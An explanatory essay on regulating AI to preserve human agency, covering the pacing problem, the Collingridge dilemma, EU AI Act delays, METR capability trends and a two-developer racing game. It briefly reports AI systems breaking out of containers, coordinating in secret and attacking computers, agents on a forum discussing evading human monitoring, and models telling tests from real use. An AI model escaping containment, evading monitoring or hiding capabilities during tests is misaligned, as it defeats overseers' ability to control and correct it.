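# Regulating AI to preserve human agency when the technology moves faster than institutions

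## The problem of keeping people in charge of fast-changing AI

AI regulation consists of the statutes, agency rules, standards and court decisions that govern how companies build artificial intelligence and how people use it. Most of it is new, and legislators have had to change some of it while still writing it, as happened with the European Union's AI Act. Tekla Emborg points out in Verfassungsblog's *The EU’s Pacing Problem* (2023) that the European Commission's first draft, in 2021, did not define general-purpose AI and addressed only systems with a specific purpose. OpenAI then released ChatGPT, a chatbot that writes text on almost any subject. It reached 100 million users in two months, while Facebook had taken four and a half years. In the last weeks of negotiation, at the end of 2023, the EU's institutions were still arguing over how the law should treat the most capable models.

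Regulating AI too late can leave people exposed to harm. It can also reduce their agency, meaning their ability to understand, make and change the decisions that shape their lives, alone or together. If AI systems take over a decision before any legislature has debated the matter, people may be unable to take it back later.

Much of the concern is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and AI agents, AI systems that carry out a task over many steps with little human intervention. The usual safeguard is human oversight, in which a person monitors an AI system and can correct, override or stop it. Agents make such oversight harder. In *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State (w/ Jill Lepore)*, Hedges recounts a July 2026 incident in which more than 1,000 AI systems broke out of their containers, coordinated in secret and attacked other computers.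 No single person could have followed that many systems step by step.

### The argument, step by step

The case for pessimism runs as follows. Each step names the later section that tests it.

1. AI changes quickly: new capabilities appear within months. Test: *Estimating whether a rule will arrive too late*.
2. Democratic institutions respond slowly. Their response time, from the first sign of a problem to a rule that someone enforces against it, usually runs to years. Test: *Estimating whether a rule will arrive too late*, and then *Making law that can act and change quickly*.
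3. What companies, governments and users do in the gap is hard to undo. Test: *Testing the claim that AI's course is inevitable*.
4. So people lose the power to decide. Test: *Choosing which decisions must stay with people*, and the two sections on human oversight that follow it.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that the delay between new AI and new law has permanent effects. If a country could easily reverse whatever happened while its parliament was debating, a late law would mean some years of harm and then a working rule. The argument also assumes, though its supporters seldom say so, that only new legislation keeps people in charge. Existing law, professional duties and an employer's own decision to leave a person with real authority can also do this while the legislature catches up, though whether they do is an empirical question.

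### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

The pacing problem is the claim that technology changes faster than the laws and institutions meant to govern it. The legal scholar Gary Marchant set out the standard version in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011). He argued that technology is accelerating while the legal system is, if anything, slowing down, with legislatures gridlocked, agencies stuck in their own procedures and courts taking years to decide cases. He expected this to leave some fields with obsolete rules and others with no meaningful oversight.

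In his introduction to *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011), Andrew Askland retells one of Marchant's examples, in which the US Congress tied certain clean-air requirements to the ozone standard then in force and made no allowance for a change in that standard. Congress could have foreseen the problem, because the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to review the standard periodically. The failure came from poor drafting rather than fast-moving technology, and better drafting can fix it. The volume's other main support for the claim that law lags behind technology is a collection of statements by experts that law trails their own fields, which shows that the belief is widespread but doesn't measure the delay.

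In *The 30-Day problem*, Enow defends slow democratic procedure in response to a Pentagon directive of January 2026 that calls for the military to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. She argues that slow procedure often reveals risks that a rushed process overlooks, and she credits the EU's long deliberations with producing a law that deals with bias, transparency and accountability. This is a plausible reason for patience, but she does not compare the results of fast and slow systems.

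The British scholar David Collingridge described a different difficulty, known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can still control it but know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. Later they know enough, but by then "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

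The history of the car illustrates the problem. *Locked into the car* (Nic Raghnaill, 2014) gives American sales for 1899 as 1,681 steam cars, 1,575 electric cars and 936 petrol cars. A government could have steered the market towards electric cars at that point for very little money, but it had no reason to. Cars were luxuries for the rich, and nobody could foresee what millions of exhaust pipes would do to city air. The Australian newspaper *The Argus* did predict in 1900 that motor traffic would make city life unbearable and kill people, but readers at the time could not tell a sound forecast from a fanciful one. By 1914 the average electric car cost $2,950 and a Ford town car $440. Filling stations, repair shops and a fuel distribution network then grew up around the petrol engine, so replacing the engine meant replacing much of that as well.

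Collingridge calls this condition entrenchment. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge’s dilemma and technoscience*, explain it as a web of technologies that depend on one another, which keeps development on its existing path. They also see a weakness in the dilemma because Collingridge is not very specific about what counts as "early" and "late". Someone drafting a rule on AI today therefore cannot tell from his book whether the time for easy change has passed.

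Experience since 1980 counts against the most pessimistic reading. Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, observes that industrial countries put millions of polluting cars on the road before cleaning them up. He argues that control caught up because even a new engine emits pollutants whose chemistry scientists already understand. But he counts harm first and control later as a success only where the delay doesn't lead to sudden collapse or irreversible damage. He finds risks harder to manage where the technology is diffuse and weakly defined, or where the danger depends on how people and governments respond to it. General-purpose AI looks more like those cases than like car exhaust, so the record on cars gives only limited reason for optimism about controlling it.

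Collingridge himself did not give up on control. According to Genus and Stirling, he wanted societies to keep several technical options open and to make decisions they could later correct. On this view, a system of many small units leaves more choices than one that depends on a few very large units with specialised and expensive infrastructure.

The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma need different solutions. A parliament that could pass laws in a week would solve the pacing problem, but it would be legislating when it knew least about the technology. *The Collingridge Dilemma and Current Policy on Robots* gives a small example: some states wrote rules for wheeled delivery robots, and the rules did not cover Spot, a legged robot, when Boston Dynamics released it.

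### Whose power to decide

Human agency exists at several levels, and people who say that AI threatens it often have different levels in mind.

One level of human agency is a person's own choices, such as what to read, what to buy and how to vote. *Into the darkness?* (Bertram, 2026) raises fears for these choices, describing political campaigns that manipulate voters by tailoring the information they see. Such campaigns can interfere with a voter's choice without forbidding anything.

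Workers and officials, such as nurses, judges and civil servants, also hold authority over particular decisions. In *The silent coup*, Dunn (2026) draws on dozens of interviews, most of them anonymous, with current and former British officials, advisers, technologists and MPs. He reports "a quiet handing over of control" in the advice and intelligence behind government decisions. One official told him that text from a large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, had ended up in an act of parliament. Parliament still had to pass the act, so the episode is evidence that AI supplies wording and advice. Anonymous interviews cannot establish how often officials simply accept that advice.

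Human agency also includes a public's control of its future, starting with the choice of whether to adopt a technology at all. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) treats the loss of this control as a problem of consent, quoting the technology critic Tristan Harris's claim that about six people are determining the future for eight billion. *Gradual disempowerment* is a slower form of this loss, in which human influence over the economy, culture and the state declines as AI replaces the people who run them.

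Public consultation can leave out basic decisions about AI. The AI company Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project convened around 1,000 Americans to help revise the "constitution" that sets out how Anthropic's AI, Claude, should behave. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* objects that the company asked people how they would adjust the machine but never asked whether it should exist.

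A rule can protect one group's agency and leave other groups exposed. Suppose a law obliges a welfare office to tell applicants when AI has assessed their claim, and gives them a real choice to have a person decide instead. The caseworker who takes over the file may have ten minutes, a summary written by the same AI system, and a manager who asks for reasons only when she departs from it. She then has little authority in practice, even though the decision is formally hers. The ministry may also have signed a ten-year contract for the system without any debate in parliament, leaving the public with no say. Anyone who writes or judges such a rule needs to state whether it is meant to protect applicants, caseworkers or the public.

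### What a rule can act on

Regulators can step in at different points in the life of an AI system.

| Point of action | What the rule governs | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Development | How a company trains and tests a system | Quality requirements for the data |
| Release | The conditions for putting a system on the market | An assessment of conformity with the law before sale |
| Use | Who may apply a system, and to what | Stricter duties for systems that estimate whether a person will reoffend |
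| Liability | Who pays after harm has occurred | An injured patient's claim against a hospital or a developer |

The examples for development, release and use come from the drafts of the AI Act that Emborg describes. Choosing when to regulate raises the Collingridge dilemma again. Rules on development apply while the technology is still easy to change, but regulators must guess at the effects. A court hearing a liability claim has the facts of an actual injury, and it can award money but cannot undo the injury.

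Rules also differ in who makes them. A legislature passes statutes, which carry the most democratic authority and usually take the longest. An agency or executive body makes more detailed rules under powers that a statute gives it. In the EU, for example, the Commission can use delegated acts to change non-essential parts of a law without a full legislative procedure, unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, objects. Soft law, which consists of codes, standards and commitments that shape conduct but courts cannot directly enforce, can appear quickly, though companies can also abandon it quickly.

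In his introduction to the volume by Marchant and colleagues, Askland recalls that the legal scholar Guido Calabresi objected to letting agencies update old statutes because agencies answer less directly to a majority of voters and may be captured by the companies they supervise. A public that hands rule-making to an agency to keep up with AI may therefore lose some of the control it was trying to preserve.

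### The main positions

Those who favor regulating now argue that a technology becomes harder to change once it is entrenched. According to Askland, lawyers and legislators who follow a technology early can influence its design before other systems come to depend on it. Emborg wanted the AI Act to give the European Commission wide powers to revise the list of high-risk uses, and also wanted a strong AI Office to supervise developers.

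Others would wait and rely on existing law. Askland, who rejects this view, summarizes their argument that courts already handle contracts, injuries and intellectual property, and that legislators can turn to a technology once it nears practical use. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* quotes Amodei, who leads Anthropic, as saying that representative governments might one day have input into Claude's constitution, but that he would not do this today "because the legislative process is so slow". That slowness is also an argument for speeding legislatures up.

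A third group would slow the technology. An open letter in March 2023, for example, called for a pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model.

Finally, some writers hold that control is already lost or nearly so. Gray (2026) argues in *AI will dissolve civilisation as we know it* that AI systems are fast passing the point where humans can understand or control them. He cites Moltbook, an internet forum for AI agents, where the agents discussed how to evade human monitoring, though he notes a suggestion that humans had hacked the forum. Bertram is similarly despairing, but he expects tyranny by the people who command the technology, and describes a world in which resistance is futile. A law that kept every AI system obedient to its owner would therefore address Gray's fear but not Bertram's. The historian Jill Lepore, in her interview with Hedges, thinks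 there is still time to change course, and notes that the rush to build data centres has made more people aware of the risks.

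## Estimating whether a rule will arrive too late

Whether a rule on AI comes too late depends on how long a government takes to respond and how far the technology moves in the meantime. A drafter can roughly estimate both, but only for a particular rule and a particular use of AI, because two rules passed on the same day can become outdated at very different speeds.

A rule may arrive too late because its wording no longer fits the technology, as happened to the states whose robot rules assumed wheels, or because people can no longer undo what happened during the wait, even if the wording still fits. Irreversible change is the more serious failure, since a drafter can often repair poor wording with an amendment. The length of the delay alone is not enough to tell whether a change can still be undone.

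### The stages of response time

Response time is easier to estimate in stages, because different institutions control them and a delay at each stage needs a different remedy. The right-hand column applies the stages to the EU AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems.

| Stage | Ends when | High-risk duties in the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Officials have reliable evidence of a problem | Before April 2021 |
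| Deciding | A government commits itself to a proposal | April 2021 |
| Drafting | The legislature has settled the text and the law enters into force | August 2024, 40 months later |
| Phasing in | The duties start to apply and companies have to obey them | December 2027, another 40 months later |
| Enforcement | An authority or court acts against a violation | After December 2027 |

People often measure response time from when a government publishes its proposal to when the law passes. Both the start and end points make the delay look shorter than it is. For the end point, *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) counts a response only if it changes an enforceable obligation, opens a formal regulatory or competition review, activates a funded programme of help or delivers material support. A minister's speech or a preliminary consultation does not count.

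The other half of the estimate is how much the technology changes during the delay. If some measure of AI doubles every *D* months, it grows by a factor of 2 to the power *T*/*D* over a delay of *T* months. A poorly chosen measure will give a poor estimate.

### The timetable of the EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its obligations have taken effect in stages since then, according to the law firm Cooley. The duties on high-risk systems, which include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, were due to apply from August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Omnibus, postponed them shortly before that date. Liu gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for these uses and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products covered by the EU's existing product laws.

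The main duties will therefore apply 80 months after the Commission proposed them, and the duties for products after 88 months. The original timetable for the main duties was 64 months, so the Omnibus added 16. Half of the 80 months come after the Act became law. If parliament had negotiated twice as fast, the main duties would apply 20 months sooner, and companies would still have had more than three years to comply.

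The full delay for these duties is at least 80 months, because officials had to notice a problem and decide to act before April 2021, and an authority must still find a violation and penalise it after December 2027. The delay directly affects human agency because the postponed duties include Article 14, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

The 80-month response time applies to only part of the Act, though. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies against reading the amendment as a broad pause. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an unofficial guide to the changes, the EU rolled back nothing that already applied and added two prohibited practices, which companies must stop by 2 December 2026.

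The Omnibus took just over eight months, while the same institutions took 40 months over the original law. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* traces it to a package that the Commission published on 19 November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026. A new set of burdensome duties would probably take longer, because the Omnibus amended a statute whose structure was already agreed, and its largest change gave companies more time. Still, its speed shows that long delays are partly a matter of political priority.

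### Converting months into capability

One widely used measure of AI progress is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The research organisation METR tracks it, usually at a success rate of 50%. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months. At that rate, it would double 5.7 times in the 40 months between the AI Act's proposal and its entry into force, growing roughly fiftyfold, for example from one minute to about 50 minutes.

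The pace has since increased. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimates the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) estimates it at 4.2 months for the horizon at an 80% success rate. The faster pace changes an estimate greatly, as the following calculation shows for the eight months of the Omnibus, the 40 months to the Act's entry into force and the 80 months to its main duties.

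| Doubling time | Growth in 8 months | Growth in 40 months | Growth in 80 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2.2 times | about 50 times | about 2,800 times |
| 4 months | 4 times | about 1,000 times | about 1 million times |
| 89 days | about 7 times | about 13,000 times | about 170 million times |

The last figure would turn a one-minute task into one that takes a person more than 300 years. That estimate is too unreliable for planning. An exponential trend can support an estimate over a year or so, but over seven years a small error in the doubling time affects the result more than anything else. The 89-day rate is also wrong for the drafting of the AI Act, most of which took place before 2024.

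Measured values, where they exist, are safer to use than extrapolations. METR's January table lists time horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. That is a sixtyfold rise in 29 months, whereas doubling every seven months would have produced about an eighteenfold rise.

In March 2026 METR published *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, with a correction that lowered its values for recent models by up to 20%. That correction is small next to a sixtyfold rise. A more serious problem is that METR's current tasks can't reliably measure the best models. In May it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at "at least 16 hours", and it considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks. The current frontier value is therefore a lower bound, and nobody can tell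 from it whether the trend has sped up or slowed down.

The length of task an AI is said to handle also depends on the success rate required. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says AI agents can reliably complete some programming tasks of about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. METR's table from the previous month, which requires a model to succeed only half the time, gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes. Regulators of systems that must not fail, such as medical devices, should use the stricter standard.

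Most importantly, the time horizon measures task length, not harm. A simple program that scores loan applications in a fraction of a second has almost no time horizon, yet a bank can use it to refuse a million people. Harm depends on what people allow a system to decide, how many people it affects, what safeguards it has and whether anyone can reverse the result. Many of the AI Act's high-risk uses resemble the loan program. A fiftyfold increase in task length barely affects the case for letting a rejected applicant ask for a human decision.

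The measure is more informative for AI agents, because a longer horizon means more steps between human checks. A rule that assumes a human reviewer at every step could become impractical within one legislative cycle. Rules with technical thresholds also become outdated quickly. Experts surveyed by Ojanen and colleagues, in a study discussed below, leaned towards regulating the computing power behind AI, but the researchers caution that such rules might soon be obsolete if models become more efficient. Drafters can ask which terms in a proposed rule would lose their meaning after three or four more doublings, then rewrite those terms or set a date for review.

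### Evidence on institutional delay

The AI Act is a single, famously complicated law. Evidence from the United States is thinner. In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) examined 684 proposed and enacted federal documents on AI whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. They report that several enacted documents took over a year to move from proposal to enactment, including three that took 664, 445 and 435 days.

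These three examples cannot show how long the gap usually is or how much it varies. They come from documents that became law, which excludes every bill that failed, and Hung and colleagues chose them to illustrate long delays. None of them imposes a contested duty on AI companies. The slowest concerns a research fellowship programme at the National Weather Service, and the other two concern AI training for government buyers and changes to systems used against human trafficking. A rule that a powerful industry opposes could well take longer than the 14 to 22 months these modest measures took, but the examples do not prove it.

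The study has firmer evidence on what the federal government has paid attention to. Only 64 of the 684 documents mention the loss of human agency and autonomy, and 16 of those describe governance measures in any detail. Nine documents mention risks from AI agents interacting with one another, and just one does so in detail, while 332 mention security weaknesses in AI systems. Hung and colleagues used a language model to classify the documents, so the smallest counts could easily be off by a few. Even so, most federal policy on AI and human agency has not yet been drafted, so any figure for the time between proposal and enactment underestimates the full delay.

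Measuring the earlier stages requires different data. Liu proposes indicators for embodied AI (AI in robots and other machines that act in the physical world) and divides the delay into three lags.

- Observational lag is the time until deployments and their effects become reliably visible. Indicators include how often companies report, how old the data are on arrival and what share of deployments the reports cover.
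- Institutional lag is the time from a verified signal to a substantive response, such as a regulatory review or a retraining programme.
- Distributive lag is the time from a measurable effect on wages, hours or regional employment to the arrival of help for the people affected.

Observing a change can be the slowest step in regulating it. Suppose mobile robots take over moving goods in a warehouse while workers continue to pick, pack and check them. The workers keep their job titles, so the employment statistics don't change, although the content of the work, its pace and the workers' control over it may all have changed. The usual robot statistics don't help much, since they measure industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees (177 worldwide in 2024), not which tasks the robots took over.

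Liu adds that a regulator's speed should be judged together with its coverage. If an inspectorate answers every reported problem within a month but only a tenth of deployments report to it, its average response time looks excellent even though it doesn't respond to problems in the other nine-tenths. Response times for software can be misleading in the same way, because regulators may not discover an incident until long after it occurs.

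Liu suggests triggers that start a review automatically. In the warehouse example, a review would begin if the operating hours of autonomous systems rose by more than 20% within a year while workers' hours in the affected tasks fell by more than 10%. Another trigger would be a single platform controlling more than half of the automated capacity in a regional market. Liu offers these thresholds as illustrations, and nobody has validated them. A company could also game them, for instance by reclassifying tasks, so he wants auditable data and regular revision. The proposal would improve an estimate mainly by replacing guesses about the noticing stage with dates.

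Experts are pessimistic about whether governments will keep up with AI. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, ran a Policy Delphi, a multi-round survey designed to bring out the range of expert views on a policy question. In the first round, in April and May 2024, 81% of respondents considered it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast over the next ten years for governments to keep up, resulting in regulatory gaps. The other respondents were neutral.

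The 81% corresponds to 18 people. Ojanen and colleagues invited 203 experts, of whom 22 answered in the first round and 29 took part in at least one of the two. The first-round panel had eight academics, seven people from NGOs and think tanks, five EU policymakers and only two from industry. People who worry about AI governance may also have been more willing to respond. The statement doesn't define how large a gap would count, so a respondent who expected minor gaps and one who expected a collapse of control could both tick "likely". The result is good evidence that informed Europeans expected governments to struggle, but it has little value as a forecast of how badly.

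The second round is more useful to someone drafting a rule. In it, 84% of respondents rated sufficient resources for enforcement as somewhat or very important for keeping the AI Act fit for new developments, the highest share for any of the six options. For a definition of AI that does not depend on a particular technology, the share was 61%. Ojanen and colleagues conclude that a law's durability depends less on clever drafting than on whether authorities have the means and political backing to enforce and update it. This fits the AI Act's timetable, where much of the delay comes after the drafting.

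### Existing law as a faster response

All of these calculations assume that the response to AI is a new law. But Dickinson argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that general legal principles against fraud, negligence and defamation already apply to AI, because they concern what a person did to someone else, not which tool the person used. If he is right, the response would take much less time, because the law is already written and the remaining delay is the time an injured person needs to bring a case and win it.

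His examples are fairly persuasive. When a chatbot falsely accuses someone of a crime, the company can be liable for defamation even if no human composed the sentence, provided the company was at fault in publishing it, for example through a defective design or by leaving the statement up after learning it was false. When an automated car crashes because of a design flaw, product liability law covers the manufacturer. If nobody can find the precise fault, courts can use a doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur*, which presumes carelessness when an accident of that kind ordinarily happens only through negligence, and requires the defendant to show that it took care. Plaintiffs whose Toyotas had suddenly accelerated were allowed to proceed even though their expert could not identify a specific software bug.

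Dickinson concedes that these methods fail for some AI accidents. A self-driving car may swerve to avoid a nonexistent obstacle, and investigators may be unable to work out how its code, training data and sensors combined to cause the error. He thinks courts could extend strict liability, under which a company pays for the injury without proof of fault, or could let insurance cover the loss.

Courts can be slow too, as one of Dickinson's own cases shows. The US Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1986 to deal with hackers. A 1996 amendment extended it to practically every computer connected to the internet, and the wording could then be read to make it a crime for an employee to break her employer's computer-use policy. Lower courts disagreed over this for decades, until the Supreme Court adopted the narrow reading in 2021. Dickinson rightly presents the case as a warning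 against statutes aimed at a technology, but it also took 25 years for the highest court to correct a known problem.

Laws that avoid naming a technology can also become outdated. Dickinson mentions the Copyright Act of 1976, which Congress tried to write in neutral terms. Home video recorders and later digital streaming still led to disputes over it. A law that applies may also go unenforced. In the study by Ojanen and colleagues, several experts complained that the EU's data protection law was weakly enforced, and some believed that ChatGPT was hardly compatible with it.

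The objection is strongest for harm to identifiable people, such as an injured patient, who can already sue. The objection is much weaker for the loss of agency, because a court generally needs a claimant who has suffered a recognised wrong, and there may be no such person when the public has gradually stopped making a decision. A drafter should therefore first check whether an existing duty covers the conduct. If it does, the relevant response time is how long that duty takes to enforce, and a better-funded regulator may help more than a new act. Rinehart, who argues for waiting, counts more than 500 federal documents on AI in the United States, but that count is little evidence that any of them protects a particular decision.

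### Law that changes technology in advance

Some scholars reject the idea that technology develops by itself and law lags behind it. One respondent to the Delphi survey called this an old argument that is not universally true, and said that regulation sets out the values that new technologies have to align with. On this view, a rule can begin to work before anyone enforces it, because companies design their products for the law they expect.

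Companies do respond to law. Dickinson reports that Bluesky, a small social network, stopped operating in Mississippi after the state required platforms to verify users' ages. He uses the case to show that regulation burdens small firms more than large ones, but it also shows that a law can change what a technology company offers. White & Case's notice on the Omnibus advised businesses to update their compliance plans to the new dates, which suggests that some had been preparing for the old ones.

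The effective response time can therefore be shorter than the official one if companies believe the deadline. The Omnibus weakens that belief. A firm that spent money to be ready for August 2026 gained no legal advantage over a competitor that did nothing, and both may now doubt the December 2027 date. The early effect on behaviour is real but fragile, so a cautious drafter would not shorten the estimated response time to account for it without evidence from the industry in question.

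### The value of waiting

Another objection is that law does lag behind, but that the lag is desirable. Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, borrows the idea of a real option from finance. A firm that has the option to build a factory, but no obligation to, can wait until it knows more about the market, and this flexibility is valuable. He argues that a regulator can similarly act now or decide later with more information, so the immediate net benefit of a new rule must be large enough to make up for the flexibility the regulator gives up.

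For example, using invented numbers, suppose a rule would cost companies 10 units and prevent all the harm from a new kind of AI system, which is equally likely to do 30 units of harm or none. Acting now has an expected net benefit of 5, which is 15 units of prevented harm minus the cost of 10. If the regulator waits until it knows whether the system is harmful, it will impose the rule only if it is, for a net benefit of 20. Since that happens half the time, waiting has an expected net benefit of 10, twice that of acting now.

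That result depends on the late rule working as well as the early one. Suppose that by the time it applies, half of the harm has happened or become irreversible. The late rule then prevents 15 units instead of 30, its expected value falls to 2.5, and acting now is better. With these numbers, waiting is better only if the late rule prevents more than 20 of the 30 units.

A slow response therefore reduces the value of the option. An investor can usually exercise a financial option at once, but a legislature that waits for evidence before deciding to act may need another 40 months to write the law, and companies may not have to obey it for 40 months after that. Slower institutions have to begin earlier, and Rinehart's argument works best for governments that have a law ready to activate. *Making law that can act and change quickly* covers ways to build this readiness.

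Waiting is also useful only if it produces information. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which AI improves rapidly while evidence about its risks emerges slowly. They acknowledge Rinehart's concern that acting early can entrench measures that don't work, but they also warn that waiting for conclusive data could leave society exposed. They also report that models now distinguish more often between tests and real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. A government that waits two years might therefore learn little more about the most serious risks.

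Rinehart replies to critics that regulators already have robust tools, including consumer protection law and product recalls, and that for existential risks detection matters more than prevention. His point about tools has the same limits as Dickinson's argument. His claim about detection is hard to accept for irreversible harms, since detecting them afterwards leaves nothing to regulate. His case for patience is good for ordinary commercial uses, where mistakes can be corrected and people compensated. Hasty rules there could do more damage than late ones.

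### Adoption and capability

The time horizon measures what the best models can do in tests. People lose their say over decisions only when someone puts a system to use, which often happens much later. Those who think alarm about the pacing problem is exaggerated argue that institutions have to keep up with adoption rather than capability, and so have far more time.

US data give this argument some support. In the Census Bureau's survey of businesses, AI use among American firms rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, an increase of about a fifth. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, and the economist Alex Tabarrok, in *AI and Employment*, both discussed these figures in August 2026. Over the same eight months, a time horizon that doubles every seven months would more than double. Physical AI probably spreads more slowly still, as Liu expects,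 because companies have to buy the machines, certify their safety, fit them into the building and reorganise the work around them.

Consumers have adopted AI faster than firms have. According to Bengio and colleagues, at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, and AI has spread more quickly than the personal computer did. In some countries more than half the population uses it, while in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share probably remains below 10%. A legislature in a country with low adoption may therefore have time to learn from other countries' mistakes, but foreign companies may settle the product's design before the legislature can influence it.

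Liu sees another reason not to rely on a slow start. Once companies have installed a general-purpose robot platform, its maker can improve the machines through software updates, and new abilities may then spread faster than the installation did. The share of firms that use AI also measures how many have adopted it, not how much they have delegated to it. A firm that uses a chatbot to tidy its emails counts the same as one that lets a system choose whom to dismiss. If one national welfare agency automates its assessments, the change affects every applicant in the country, but the figure in the business survey does not change.

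The right measure of speed therefore depends on the rule. Someone drafting a law on AI in hiring should find out what share of employers screen applicants with AI, how fast that share is growing, and how often a person overturns the result. For a law on frontier developers, adoption elsewhere in the economy is nearly irrelevant. The AI systems that broke out of their containers in July 2026 and attacked other computers did not need many customers to do so, and a regulator who had waited for the business survey to rise would have been relying on the wrong measure.

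## Testing the claim that AI's course is inevitable

A late rule can still return a decision to people if they can change course when it arrives, but many people in AI policy doubt that they will be able to. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed six US Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024, in which 21 people testified over 15 hours. William Dally of NVIDIA, whose chips train most large AI models, told the senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle". Senator Cory Booker had used the same image at an earlier hearing.

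Technological inevitability is the claim that companies will develop a technology and society will adopt it whatever people or governments choose. It usually mixes three claims that need different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Technology follows its own logic | Groups with different aims and funding keep arriving at the same designs and uses | Designs and uses vary with law, money and politics, and societies leave workable technologies unused |
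| Competition forces everyone on | Developers who would prefer to slow down carry on because a rival would gain | Rivals slow down together under a common rule, or one holds back and loses little |
| Adoption has gone too far to reverse | Organisations try to stop using AI and find that they can't function | Organisations drop or restrict AI at a bearable cost |

Leach points out that industry witnesses described AI as unstoppable and also as so fragile that strict regulation would stall it. These descriptions can both be true only if regulation stalls AI in one country while others keep developing it. That is an argument about competition, and it doesn't show that technology develops by itself.

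### Technological determinism and its critics

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops according to its own logic and that society has to adapt. The economist Robert Heilbroner defended a moderate version in *Do Machines Make History?* (1967). He observed that technology rarely leaps far ahead of existing knowledge, and that inventors often make the same discovery independently at about the same time. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray, for example, filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on the same day in 1876.

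Some predictions about AI go much further. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces them to writers who extended exponential trends over very long periods. In 1909, the historian Henry Adams used the growth of coal mining to predict that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects human and artificial intelligence to merge in the mid-2040s. He accepts that each technology eventually levels off, but argues that a new one always takes over and continues the exponential rise.

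Critics have also made inaccurate forecasts by fitting curves. In 2005 Theodore Modis, Kurzweil's most persistent opponent, fitted a levelling-off curve to internet adoption and expected it to settle at around 72%. Adoption in the United States is now about 92%. Fisher and Severini conclude that the two sides disagree mainly about how history works, a question technical expertise cannot settle. Legislators therefore have no reason to treat an engineer's forecast of society in 2045 as an engineering result.

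Historians and sociologists who study particular technologies mostly reject determinism. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* (1998) gives the example of the household refrigerator, which could have run on gas. Electric models won because the power industry influenced what consumers bought. Leach also retells a case from the political theorist Langdon Winner, in which University of California researchers developed a mechanical tomato harvester that suited large farms and eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. An organisation representing farmworkers sued over the use of public money. The critics were objecting to a decision about what a public university should fund, but many people dismissed them as opponents of progress.

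These examples are good evidence that people choose between designs and decide who benefits. They are weaker evidence that people control what gets invented, because a determinist can reply that someone would have invented mechanical refrigeration anyway. The same may be true of large language models. But whether a welfare office will let such a model assess claims is a separate question, and human agency depends heavily on the answer.

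People can also expect AI to transform society without thinking governments are helpless. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) criticises Senator Bernie Sanders for describing AI as an outside force that acts on Americans. Yet Sanders proposes a 32-hour week without loss of pay and higher taxes on the wealthy, so he thinks politics can change the result.

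### Competition as a two-developer game

The competition claim is harder to dismiss because it holds even if every developer can choose freely. Suppose developers A and B each decide whether to slow down for safety or to race. The invented numbers below show how much each developer values each outcome, with A's value first.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

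If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing. A does better by racing whatever B does, so racing is A's dominant strategy. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had slowed. Persuading them that racing is harmful would not change their choices unless it changed how they value the outcomes.

Now suppose that a regulator reliably imposes a penalty of 2 on any developer that races.

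| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

When a common rule is enforced, slowing gives developer A a payoff of 3 instead of 2 if developer B slows, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. Slowing is better for each developer whatever the other does, so both slow and get 3. With these payoffs, competition forces developers to keep racing only while nobody can enforce a common rule.

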